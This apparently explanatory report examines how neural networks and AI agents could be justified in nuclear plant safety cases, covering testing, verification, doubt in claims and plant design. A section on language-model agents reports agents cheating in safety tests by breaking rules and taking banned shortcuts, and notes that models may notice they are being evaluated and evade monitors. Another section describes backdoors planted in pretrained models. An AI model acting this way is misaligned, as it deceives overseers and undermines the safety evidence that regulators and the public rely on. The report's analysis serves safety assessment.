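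The makers could therefore keep perfect records, and the independent team could check every one, without anyone noticing the problem. To find it, someone had to ask when the engineers recorded the leaks. Adelard wants owners to show that their data is relevant, trustworthy and sufficient, and a careful review against those criteria might have caught this mistake. But reviewers find only the gaps they think to look for, and they get limited help from standards. In 2021 Adelard criticised an international standard for low-speed automated driving that required only about five tests and excluded sensors based on machine learning. More standards have appeared since, but Adelard expects any definition of good practice to become outdated quickly.

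Testers also learn less from independent tests of a neural network. To check the 160-bar limit in conventional code, they can try 159, 160 and 161 bar, and they can infer what happens at 170 because they have read the comparison in the code. A neural network may give the right answer for two neighbouring inputs and a wrong one between them, and such errors may be far from any limit that testers would think to try. For a network with ten inputs, testing every combination of ten values per input takes 10 billion tests. At 1,000 a second, these take 116 days and still leave gaps between the values. Some networks attach a confidence score to each answer, but Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the chance of being right, and advises against relying on them in operation.

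Suppose the engineers record 100 leaks with the pumps running, add them to the data and retrain the network. The new version catches most leaks at full power, but it misses 20 of the 200 quiet leaks in the old test, compared with two for the first version. ONR's consultants warn that such repairs affect behaviour on all inputs and are likely to introduce new errors. Even changing the order of the training examples can produce a significantly different model. The independent checks and the operating record therefore both have to start again.

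Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. It therefore relies mainly on the surrounding system to cope with the component's failures.

### Models that people can read

Owners can avoid some of these problems by choosing a decision tree instead. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the pressure is above 150 bar, with an answer at the end of each branch. The questions and their limits are set in training, but people can read the result. If the engineers had trained a tree on the leak recordings, its first question might have been whether the background noise was below 60 decibels, and a reviewer would probably have questioned what that had to do with leaks.

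Repairs to a decision tree are also easier to contain, because an engineer can edit one branch by hand and know exactly which inputs the change affects. Retraining the whole tree would lose that advantage.

The benefit shrinks as the tree grows. A tree that asks five questions on each branch has at most 32 endings, and a reviewer can check them in an afternoon. With 20 questions on each branch, it can have more than a million. Trees are also a poor fit for raw sound or pictures, where no single measurement means much, and their output changes in steps, which makes them awkward for controlling a valve that should move smoothly. Adelard notes that trees may be less effective than other models. Still, an owner who wants to use a neural network should first show how much worse a small tree would do. If the tree catches 95 leaks in 100 and the network catches 97, catching two more leaks may not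 justify giving up a model that people can check.

### Looking inside a neural network

Other methods try to explain a network after training. Two common ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a particular answer. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the network's answer changes and fits a simple formula to the results. If the engineers applied such a method to the leak monitor, they might find that the sound of the pumps influenced its answer far more than the hiss of escaping water did. They could then fix the data before the network entered service.

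Explaining a model's individual answers would help find faults, but it provides weaker evidence that none remain, because an explanation of one answer may not hold for the next. In its 2021 report for ONR, Adelard distinguishes knowing why a system took an action from knowing enough to predict what it will do, and a safety case needs the latter.

Explanations can also persuade people that they understand more than they do. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield worries that reviewers may mistake a tool's fluent output for a real grasp of the risks.

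Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go further and try to find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) describes an attempt on Gemma-3-1b, a small Google language model with about a billion adjustable numbers. Lee used another language model to write 1,304 questions and answers from official documents about boiling water reactors, then trained Gemma on 80 per cent of them, leaving its original numbers fixed and adjusting only a small set of added ones.

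Next, he compared the model before and after this training. He looked only at the last layer of neurons, the model's main processing units, and picked the six whose average activity had changed most. He then silenced them by setting their output to zero, first one at a time, then all together. He scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

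| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training on reactor documents | 0.027 |
| After training | 0.150 |
| After training, most influential neuron silenced | 0.147 |
| After training, all six neurons silenced | 0.139 |

Silencing all six neurons made some answers vaguer. One question was what happens when a plant loses all its AC power. The trained model's answer covered the steam-driven pumps that would keep the reactor supplied with water and the batteries that the pumps' controls depended on. With the neurons silenced, the answer contained little more than the loss of power and the reactor shutdown.

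Lee sees the method as a path towards AI that meets nuclear standards, and suggests that operators could monitor such neurons to check a model's reasoning. The results fall far short of supporting that. Training raised the score by 0.123, and silencing the six neurons lowered it by 0.011, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from somewhere else. Lee did not silence six randomly chosen neurons for comparison. He describes one neuron as handling the logic of procedures, but silencing it alone made no statistically significant difference to the score.

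Lee acknowledges that the score doesn't measure factual accuracy. An answer that told operators to open a valve instead of closing it could still match most of the reference wording. He also calls for tests on other models and at larger scales.

Researchers will probably trace much more of what networks do as experiments improve. But engineers making a safety case need to show that a dangerous behaviour is absent, and finding the neurons behind some good answers doesn't rule out a bad answer produced elsewhere in the network.

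### Proving what a small network cannot do

Formal verification can show that a behaviour is absent. Engineers state a property, such as "if the water level is below 20 per cent, the network never sets the flow below half", and a program searches for any input that breaks it. If the program proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those between test points.

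For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2*x* − *y* + 1), where *x* lies between 0 and 1 and *y* between 0 and 2, then 2*x* − *y* + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The program calculates such ranges layer by layer until it has limits on the network's final output. If these limits are too loose to prove the property, it divides the input ranges into smaller ones and tries again.

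The work can grow very quickly as neurons are added, because each neuron of this kind is either off, with an output of zero, or on. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of on and off neurons. Verification programs succeed by ruling out huge groups of combinations at once.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for the kind of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Levy and Perl later used to check their statistical tool. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs. For most of the networks, they proved that if another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, the network would not report that the way was clear. They also found inputs that violated some other properties. Tools have since handled much larger networks. By 2022, an annual competition for these tools included an image classifier with 138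 million parameters, but the questions concerned very small changes to individual pictures. A proof for a network of that size covers a tiny part of the inputs it could receive.

The feedwater network could be small enough for stronger proofs, since it might need only a dozen inputs and a few hundred neurons. Engineers could also rerun the proofs after each retraining, which answers part of Adelard's objection about repairs.

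A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If a level sensor sticks at a normal reading while the steam generator dries out, the feedwater network can satisfy its proven property and still send too little water. To rule this out, engineers would have to include the plant and its sensors in the proof, which would then depend on whether their model of the plant is right. As Bloomfield points out for software in general, a proof still leaves doubts about the model, the choice of properties and the tools. For instance, a tool that assumes exact arithmetic could prove a property that fails when the plant's computer rounds its numbers. These doubts are narrower than those about an unverified network, and engineers can investigate them one at a time. An owner who wants a neural network to control a valve therefore has a good reason to keep it small enough to verify.

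### Language-model agents

None of these remedies works well for an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions using tools such as a search engine or a maintenance database. Its input can be any text, its possible actions are hard to list, and it has billions of adjustable numbers. An agent can also break the rules of its task to reach a goal, which a feedwater network cannot do.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, reports that AI agents cheated in 0.8 per cent of safety-test runs for the best model and 62.8 per cent for the worst. These tests counted broken rules rather than failures to do a job that a plant needed, so the lower figure is not equivalent to one failure in 125 demands, which would fall within the range for a Class 2 system.

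Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) classed an action as cheating in its own tests if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in that study took banned shortcuts in tests of hacking ability. An agent can cheat in this sense without harming anything, for example by looking up the answer to a puzzle, and it could cause an upset while following every rule if it misread a valve number.

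An average over test scenarios can also hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. If a test had 25 scenarios, and a model cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the others, its average would be 0.8 per cent. Operators of a station whose work resembled that scenario should expect the model to cheat in one run in five.

To apply the rate to a plant, engineers would need to know how often the agent has a similar incentive to misbehave and what happens when it does.

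- If every task were like the tests, a rate of 0.8 per cent would mean 146 broken rules a year.
- If one task in 1,000 were like the tests, it would mean about one broken rule in seven years.
- If one in 100 of those broken rules led to an upset, it would mean about one upset in 700 years.

The same test result fits all three figures, and the tracker can't show which is closest to the truth.

The counts are uncertain. AISI used a language model to search each run's records for cheating, and treats its rates as lower bounds because that monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards institute, says its figures from similar work show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A model that suspects a test may also behave differently, which makes the results less representative of real work. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December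 2026) that one pre-release model usually considered the possibility that it was in an evaluation.

The risk could grow even if models keep cheating at the same rate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

These rates are still useful for comparing models on the same tasks. An owner doesn't need a precise failure rate to reject an agent that breaks the rules in more than half of its runs. The lowest rate on the tracker is a reason to investigate that agent further, but it cannot be used as a reliability figure in a safety case.

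### Attackers choose the inputs

All the failure rates so far assume that inputs arrive by chance. If input *i* makes up a share *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of everything a network receives, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the network fails on that input and 0 when it does not, the failure probability is

*P* = Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> · *f*<sub>*i*</sub>

Engineers can keep *P* small by making sure the network fails only on rare inputs. But an attacker who controls the readings can send one of those inputs every time, which raises its share of the inputs, and therefore *P*, to 1.

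Suppose the feedwater network mishandles one combination of readings in a billion. If it receives a new random combination every second, it will receive one it mishandles about once in 32 years. An attacker with a stolen copy of the network could try a million combinations a second on an ordinary computer and expect to find a bad one in about 17 minutes. If the attacker can also alter the sensor readings, neither the rarity of bad combinations nor the use of duplicate copies of the network offers protection.

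Researchers have shown that inputs can be designed to fool a neural network. ONR's 2021 report describes barely visible changes to a picture that make a network misidentify it, and a patterned T-shirt that hid its wearer from a system for detecting people. The report adds that some of these attacks fail in practice because computers store pixels as whole numbers and the rounding destroys the pattern, although later researchers found a way round this. Many attacks also require direct access to the model and its inputs, so a well-isolated control network would be much harder to attack than a camera in a public place. But Adelard warns that plant computers thought to be cut off from the outside world often are not.

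An attacker may also tamper with the model before the station receives it. Many developers start with a model that another company has trained, and ONR's consultants warn that such a model could contain a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only in particular circumstances. Suppose the backdoor is triggered by one combination of four sensor readings, each with 100 possible values. A random test would have a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering it. Even the 46,000 tests that can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the backdoor.

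Conventional software has security flaws too, and an attack undermines its failure statistics in the same way, but neural networks differ in how they are repaired. ONR expects owners to treat a security update like any other software change, and accepts that fast-moving threats are hard to reconcile with the process for modifying safety systems. For a neural network, such an update may mean retraining and a full set of new checks. Until this is done, the station has to take the network out of service or run it with a weakness that attackers may already know about.

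## How doubt about the evidence should change the bar

An owner must state a failure rate in the safety case. Even after tests, data reviews and whatever proofs are possible, that rate may be wrong, and an error is more likely for a neural network than for a conventional program. A regulator who treats the rate as certain can accept far more risk than the bar allows.

### Chance and doubt

Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, even one known to be fair. If the coin may be bent, we are also uncertain how often it lands heads, and a few hundred tosses would reduce that uncertainty. Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, calls the first "uncertainty in the world" and the second "uncertainty about the world".

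A protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands involves the first kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows which demand it will miss. The safety case behind that figure involves the second. The testers may have left out a type of accident, or the test harness may have accepted a wrong answer. Doubt is the probability that a claim in the safety case is false.

Anyone deciding whether to switch the system on faces both. If *x* is the doubt, *q* the failure probability when the claim is true and *Q* the failure probability when it is false, the chance of failure on the next demand is

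*P* = (1 − *x*)·*q* + *x*·*Q*

Suppose that an assessor is 99.9 per cent sure that the system fails once in 10,000 demands, and thinks it might otherwise fail every time. Then

*P* = 0.999 × 1/10,000 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 1.1 in 1,000

The expected failure probability is 11 times the claimed one, and about nine-tenths of it comes from a doubt of one in a thousand.

Assessors often state their confidence in a claim but refuse to guess how bad the system is if the claim is false. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case. If the assessor has doubt *x* that the failure probability is below *y*, the most pessimistic belief that fits is that the system fails with probability exactly *y* if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The expected failure probability is then at most *x* + *y* − *xy*. If the claim is that the failure probability is below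 1 in 10,000, the assessor has to be 99.91 per cent sure of it to use a figure of 1 in 1,000 in the plant's risk calculation. To use 1 in 100,000, the assessor needs more than 99.999 per cent confidence in a bound stricter than 1 in 100,000. Bloomfield and his co-authors doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them.

Doubt raises the average even without such an extreme assumption. Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 3 in 1,000, in the middle of the SIL 2 band, but that it could be several times higher or lower. The higher values raise the average more than the lower ones reduce it. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is about 67 per cent sure that the system belongs in SIL 2 or better, yet the average failure probability is 1 in 100, on the border with SIL 1.

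The three researchers also asked 12 safety experts to judge a nuclear case study. Three of the experts had such strong doubts that they gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident of SIL 2 or better, and their average failure rate was also about 1 in 100.

### Doubt in the feedwater example

The feedwater network may cause at most 0.1 upsets a year. Suppose that its engineers are 99 per cent sure it meets this limit, and that it would cause an upset every month if they were wrong. The expected number of upsets in a year is

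0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 12 = 0.219

This is more than twice the bar. Claiming a lower rate cannot solve the problem, because the doubt alone adds 0.12. Even if the engineers were 99 per cent sure that the network would never cause an upset, it would still miss the bar.

Reducing the doubt helps much more. Halving it to 0.5 per cent removes about 0.06 upsets a year, as much as cutting the claimed rate from 0.1 to 0.04. For this reason, a British study group on computers in safety-critical work discussed a companion to ALARP called "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP). Under ACARP, an owner would have to keep paying for checks that reduce doubt, even if they changed nothing in the system. British regulators had not adopted ACARP as a formal rule when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote.

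The owner can also limit the harm if the claim is false. If the station withdraws the network after its first upset and goes back to the old controller, a bad network causes one upset instead of 12. With a claimed rate of 0.09, the expected number for the first year is

0.99 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0991

This just meets the bar if the crew recognise the network as the cause. If they blame a sticking valve and need three upsets to identify the network, the total is about 0.12 and the network does not meet the bar.

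A withdrawal rule works better when an upset at one reactor triggers withdrawal across the whole fleet. Suppose all 94 American reactors run the same bad network and together have about three upsets a day. If operators switch the network off at each reactor only after that reactor's first upset, there will be 94 upsets. If they switch it off everywhere within a day of the first upset at any reactor, there will be about four, unless something such as a grid disturbance triggers the fault everywhere at once.

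The protection system's failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is a claim as well. Suppose that the engineers have 1 per cent doubt about it, and that the true rate would be 1 in 1,000 if they were wrong. If their doubts about the network and the protection system are unrelated, the expected core damage frequency is about 4 in a million a year. But one mistake could undermine both claims, such as a wrong assumption about a sensor that both systems use. In that case, the expected frequency is

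0.99 × 0.1 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 12 × 1/1,000 ≈ 121 in a million a year

That is over the American working limit for the whole plant. So the owner needs to know how much doubt there is about each claim, and which claims would fail together.

### Why a new system carries the most doubt

*Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) applies this reasoning to systems that nobody can prove safe before they go into service. Regulators approve such systems after long and expensive analysis, and operation sometimes proves the analysis wrong, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. In early operation, a reasonable person should assume a much higher risk than the approved figure, and that risk depends mostly on how likely the figure is to be wrong.

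*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a set of slides about the same work, gives an invented example. Nine in ten new airliner types have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, as claimed, but one in ten has an accident once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, 10,000 times the claimed figure. Proving an even lower rate for the good types would not noticeably reduce that passenger's risk.

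A fallback claim would lower the passenger's risk. Suppose the analysts can also argue, on separate grounds, that the accident rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000 even if their main claim is wrong, and are 99 per cent sure of this. The risk then falls to about 1 in 50,000. Safety cases often contain such arguments, which would add nothing if the main claim were certain. Strigini thinks regulators are right to welcome them.

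All these calculations need a figure for the doubt, and experts are poorly placed to supply one. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that people judge probabilities well in jobs such as weather forecasting, where they soon learn whether they were right. A software assessor may see only a few products in a career and never learn their true failure rates. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) suggests that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much.

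Under the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, if none of 50 comparable claims has turned out to be false, the chance that the next one is false is 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. To justify the 99.9 per cent confidence in the first example, an assessor would need a record of about 1,000 comparable systems with no false claims. No power reactor has a record for neural-network controllers, so under this rule the starting confidence in them would be 50 per cent. Other evidence can raise that figure, but the engineers in the feedwater example would need a lot of it to justify their 99 per cent.

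### Combining belief with clean tests

One successful test is enough to rule out the pessimistic assumption that a false claim means failure every time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives more weight to the possibilities that made the observed result likely. But using it requires a starting belief about how likely each possible failure rate is, and assessors rarely have one. If they choose one because it is mathematically convenient, they may introduce optimism without noticing.

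*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) offers a way round this, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one or two beliefs. The method then uses whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with them gives the most pessimistic conclusion once the test results are included.

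In one of their cases, an expert is 90 per cent sure that a system has no faults at all and says nothing about the other 10 per cent. The system then passes 1,000 tests. If a faulty version fails with probability *z*, the expected failure probability is

*P* = 0.1 · *z* · (1 − *z*)<sup>1000</sup> / (0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − *z*)<sup>1000</sup>)

The worst value of *z* for this figure is about 1.04 in 1,000. Much larger or smaller values do little harm, because the system would either almost certainly have failed a test or hardly ever fail at all. A system with a rate of 1.04 in 1,000 passes all the tests about 35 per cent of the time, so passing them lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10 to 3.8 per cent. Multiplying that probability by the failure rate gives about 4 in 100,000.

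On the same 1,000 tests alone, the 3/*n* rule supports a bound no tighter than 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The two figures measure slightly different things, but most of the improvement clearly comes from the starting belief. The table applies the same formula to weaker beliefs.

| Starting belief that the system is fault-free | Worst-case expected failure probability after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 4 in 100,000 |
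|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 25,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 3,600 | 7,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 28,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 380 | 67,000 |

If assessors have no belief that a system is free of faults, and no other belief to replace it, the worst case is that the system nearly always fails and has passed its tests by extraordinary luck. No number of tests without a failure can rule that out.

Rushby suggests using this for nuclear protection systems, whose owners traditionally rely on statistical testing and do not count the chance that the software is perfect. If the owner can show that this chance is at least 90 per cent, testers can support an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by showing that the software, if imperfect, fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. That would cut the number of tests needed for 99 per cent confidence from 46,000 to 4,600.

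A single failure refutes the argument that a system is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a product with a reputation for perfection fails, engineers normally take it out of service and find out why. The owner should not be able to keep using it by accepting a slightly worse estimate of its reliability.

### Why a neural network cannot borrow this belief

An expert can reasonably be 90 per cent sure that a system of a few hundred lines of code has no faults. The expert might argue that the task and design are simple and a proof covers most of the system, so the makers may well have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues contrast this with a system "too complex to be correct", which is bound to fail eventually, however rarely. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) likewise limits the possibility of perfection to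 "sufficiently simple software".

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two ways to support the belief that a product is fault-free. Either its maker has produced a series of similar products that all seem to have been fault-free, or the maker's checks are known to catch nearly every fault. Makers of neural networks for reactors have no such series, and nobody knows what share of faults their checks catch. The leak monitor, for example, passed its checks with a fault that made it useless at full power.

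Some errors may also be impossible to remove. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) divide a network's error into three parts. The first arises because training did not find the best network of the chosen design, and the second because even the best network of that design is less accurate than the best possible network. The third remains for any possible network, because the inputs do not contain enough information to determine the answer. If a small leak and a worn bearing sometimes produce identical recordings, a leak monitor has to be wrong about one of them.

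Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers aim to reduce the first two parts to zero, and that assessors express some confidence that the developers have succeeded. The aim is sensible, but an assessor would have little basis for high confidence, and the third part would remain anyway.

The assessor can start from a weaker belief, for instance 90 per cent confidence that the network fails at most once in 1,000 demands. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is 1.04 in 1,000. After 10,000 it is 1.004 in 1,000. It never drops below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has stated no belief about any lower rate. Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too cautious for most real experts, who would become more optimistic after so many successes.

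*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper with a reactor safety example, finds that when tests may resemble one another, more clean results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. A very long perfect run starts to suggest that the tests were all much the same. This cannot happen if the assessor gives the system some chance of being fault-free, but that assumption is again hard to justify for a neural network.

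Small networks may be an exception. Strigini and Povyakalo count only violations of safety requirements as faults. If engineers have proved that a network never cuts the feedwater flow below half when the water level is low, an assessor could reasonably give it a good chance of being free of that fault, allowing for doubts about the sensors and the proof.

### Choosing a policy

Regulators can allow for doubt in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose a station can choose between two feedwater networks.

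- Network A is large. Its engineers are 99 per cent sure that it causes at most 0.05 upsets a year, but it could cause 12 if they are wrong.
- Network B is small, with proven limits on its output. Its engineers are only 95 per cent sure that it causes at most 0.09 upsets a year, but the limits keep it to 0.2 if they are wrong.

| Policy | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected upsets of at most 0.1 a year | Fails (0.17) | Passes (0.096) |
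| At least 99% confidence in 0.1 a year | Passes | Fails |
| Safety margin: claimed rate at most half the bar | Passes | Fails |
| Ceiling: no network may claim better than 0.2 a year | Fails | Fails |
| Refusal of all neural networks | Fails | Fails |
| Expected risk, with withdrawal after the first upset | Passes (0.06) | Passes (0.096) |

**Expected risk** is the only one of the first three policies that leads to choosing the safer network, because it accounts for how bad the network is when the claim is false. But it depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well. If the doubt about network A were 3 per cent instead of 1, the network's expected upsets would rise from 0.17 to 0.41 a year.

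A **required confidence level** is easier to audit, but it treats a false claim that leads to 0.2 upsets the same as one that leads to 12. High confidence is also hard to reach in a long safety case. If an argument depends on 20 claims, each with 1 per cent doubt, the doubt about the whole could be as high as 20 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence overall, the owner would need 99.75 per cent confidence in each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar calculation for advanced AI models and adds that even 95 per cent may easily be too low where the risk is high.

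An **added safety margin** has a precedent at Sizewell B. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported the original requirement of 1 in 10,000 for the computers, so it was replaced with a claim of 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody settled how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. Bloomfield and colleagues would go further and reduce a claim by about two SILs, or a factor of 100, where it rests mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a standard. Even that might not be enough for Network A's claim, which could be wrong by a factor of 240.

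A **ceiling** applies the same limit to every system of one kind, whatever its makers say, as ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 does for a single computer-based system. *Safety and Assurance Cases*, Adelard's history of the subject, says that a limit of this size originally reflected what testers could practically demonstrate and made no allowance for doubt about their assumptions. A regulator could base a ceiling for neural networks on that doubt. If no assessor can credibly get below 1 per cent doubt, and a bad network might fail on every demand, the regulator should accept no claim better than about 1 in 100 for any network. The station could still use networks A and B under their ceiling of 0.2 upsets a year if it improved its protection to one failure in 200,000.

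**Refusal** makes sense where a false claim would be disastrous and nothing else would limit the harm. Adelard accepts that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications. A network that replaced the whole trip system would be a clear candidate for refusal, especially as the existing system already works.

Supporters of precaution would reject more AI systems than a regulator who went by expected risk alone. They can argue that estimates of uncertainty tend to be too low, because owners submit the systems their engineers feel sure about, and some of those engineers feel sure because they have missed something. A reactor accident is also irreversible and harms neighbours who did not choose the risk. These are good reasons to use pessimistic numbers and give large accidents extra weight, but weaker reasons to give up on numbers, because without them a regulator cannot tell a system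 that adds 1 in a billion to the yearly risk from one that adds 1 in 1,000.

### Relaxing controls as experience grows

Both networks can be approved if they will be withdrawn after the first upset, because withdrawal changes what happens when the claim is false. An owner can extend this idea by starting with strict controls and removing them as the record improves. Aviation does something similar. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict decades of safe flight when a new airliner enters service. The evidence only has to cover the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying.

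The worst-case method shows how soon such trust in the feedwater network could be justified. The table is based on a claimed rate of 0.09 upsets a year, and a rate of at most 12 a year if the claim is false.

| Time without an upset | Expected upsets a year, if 99% sure at the start | If 90% sure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 1.28 |
| 1 month | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 6 months | 0.097 | 0.17 |
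| 1 year | 0.094 | 0.13 |
| 4 years | 0.091 | 0.100 |

At 99 per cent, the network meets the bar after about four and a half months, and the owner could then consider dropping the withdrawal rule. At 90 per cent, it takes about four years. The improvement slows because the worst case changes. A month without an upset makes 12 upsets a year unlikely, but two a year remains quite possible and takes much longer to rule out.

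At 90 per cent confidence, even the withdrawal rule is not enough for the first year, since the expected number of upsets would be 0.18. The owner would have to start with something stricter, such as running the network alongside the old controller for a year without letting it move any valves, while engineers compared the two. This is safe but gives weaker evidence, because the readings never reflect the network's decisions. The network could then control the flow at steady full power with an engineer on watch, and later during changes of power.

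Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give a rule for the pace of deployment. They calculate how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, rather than whether it is safe for life. They call this the confidence horizon, and each safe period extends it. The horizon counts operation across all stations, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If one station may use the system for a year, two may use it for only six months each.

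The main example is self-driving cars, where starting beliefs again matter a lot. A car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the car was 100 times safer than the target would need 69 million miles.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has completed 200 trials in new conditions. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old conditions raises confidence only from 84 to 90 per cent, and more trials in the old conditions would add almost nothing. A clean record in Florida would therefore help the Finnish station in the earlier example somewhat, but the station would still need a record of operating through its own winters.

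Staging can also hide a circular argument, because a clean first year supports a second but cannot justify the first, when the doubt was greatest and the station's neighbours bore the risk. The controls have to make that first year acceptable even if the network is bad. The owner must also return to the strict controls after retraining the network, and Zhao and colleagues limit their framework to networks that stay fixed in operation. After four quiet years, an owner may be reluctant to tighten the controls again.

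### When caution costs more than it saves

Waiting for better evidence can be dangerous too. Adelard mentions approaches that weigh the safety benefit of a project against the safety risk of not doing it. The clearest cases are in cleaning up old nuclear sites. Suppose an ageing waste store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak each year, and workers with conventional remote tools would need 15 years to empty it, while a robot guided by a neural network would need five.

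If the danger falls steadily as the store empties, the total chance of a leak is 0.75 per cent with the workers and 0.25 per cent with the robot. The robot could also cause a serious release. Suppose its makers are 99 per cent sure that the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, but the chance is 1 in 100 a year if they are wrong. This adds about 0.1 per cent over five years, for a total of 0.35 per cent, less than half the risk with the workers. The chance that the makers are wrong could rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent before the robot became the worse choice.

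A regulator who asked for another year of tests would leave the full store in place for that year, at a risk of 0.1 per cent. The robot adds the same amount of risk in total, so the tests could not reduce the overall risk even if they removed every doubt.

The workers are at risk as well. If 20 of them each receive 5 mSv a year for 15 years, their combined dose is 1,500 mSv. On the usual assumption of about one fatal cancer for every 20,000 mSv, there is roughly a 1 in 13 chance of a fatal cancer among them. A strict rule against neural networks would protect the public from the robot's mistakes, but these workers would bear some of the risk.

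This argument does not apply to the feedwater network. The station already has a working controller, so a delay while the engineers collect more evidence mostly costs money and does not expose anyone to radiation.

Even at the waste store, the benefits depend on claims that could be false. The owner who wants to buy the robot may also have estimated the chance of a leak. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk would be about 0.075 per cent with the workers and 0.125 per cent with the robot, so using the workers would be safer for the public, though slower. A fair comparison has to include doubt on both sides.

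The regulator also has options besides approval and delay. The robot could start with the least radioactive containers, where a dropped load would harm nobody outside the building, while workers used remote tools to handle the ones most likely to leak.

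## Designing the plant so that less depends on the AI

Starting the robot on the least radioactive containers would make its failures less harmful, even though it would not make the robot more reliable. The same approach works for AI elsewhere in a station. Engineers often cannot show that a neural network rarely fails, but they can usually choose what it controls, how far it can move a valve and what happens when it goes wrong.

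### Three ways to justify an AI component

Adelard's March 2026 report for ONR describes three claims that an owner can make about the plant around an AI component.

- The AI's failure does no harm. For example, a neural network may adjust the feedwater flow by up to 2 per cent either side of the old controller's setting, and engineers have shown that the plant runs normally at any flow in that band.
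- The AI's failure could do harm, but other equipment or people prevent it. The feedwater network in the earlier examples needs this claim, because it sets the whole flow and relies on the protection system to trip the reactor.
- The AI adds a risk but removes a greater one. A robot that inspects a radioactive tank can get stuck, but it spares workers the dose they used to receive.

The claim of harmless failure needs the least evidence about the network, because the owner only has to know the full range of its outputs. Software can enforce the 2 per cent band, or a mechanical stop can limit the valve's travel. The owner also has to limit how fast the flow changes because, as Adelard warns, neural networks can be oversensitive to noise in their inputs. A flow that swung between 2 per cent high and 2 per cent low every few seconds would stay within the band but wear out the valve. A random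 number generator confined to the same band would be just as safe as the network, so to satisfy the ALARP duty the owner still has to show that the network is preferable to conventional equipment.

The tank robot's owner has to include the risk of recovering from its failures. Suppose workers receive a combined dose of 20 mSv when they inspect the tank themselves and 50 mSv when they fetch a stuck robot. The robot then reduces the total dose if it gets stuck in fewer than two inspections out of five. Six successful trials in a row would show this with 95 per cent confidence, though few reactor controllers will have such a low bar.

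A safety case usually combines these claims. An owner who relies on other equipment to prevent the harm has to show that this equipment still works when the AI fails, and this takes most of the engineering work.

### How a guard works

Besides an alarm, the system needs a backup and a rule for switching to it, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out in its review of defences for AI that predicts its surroundings. For the feedwater network, the steps could be as follows.

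1. A monitor compares the sensor readings with one another and with the ranges in the training data. If a reading is missing, frozen or outside its range, the backup controller takes over.
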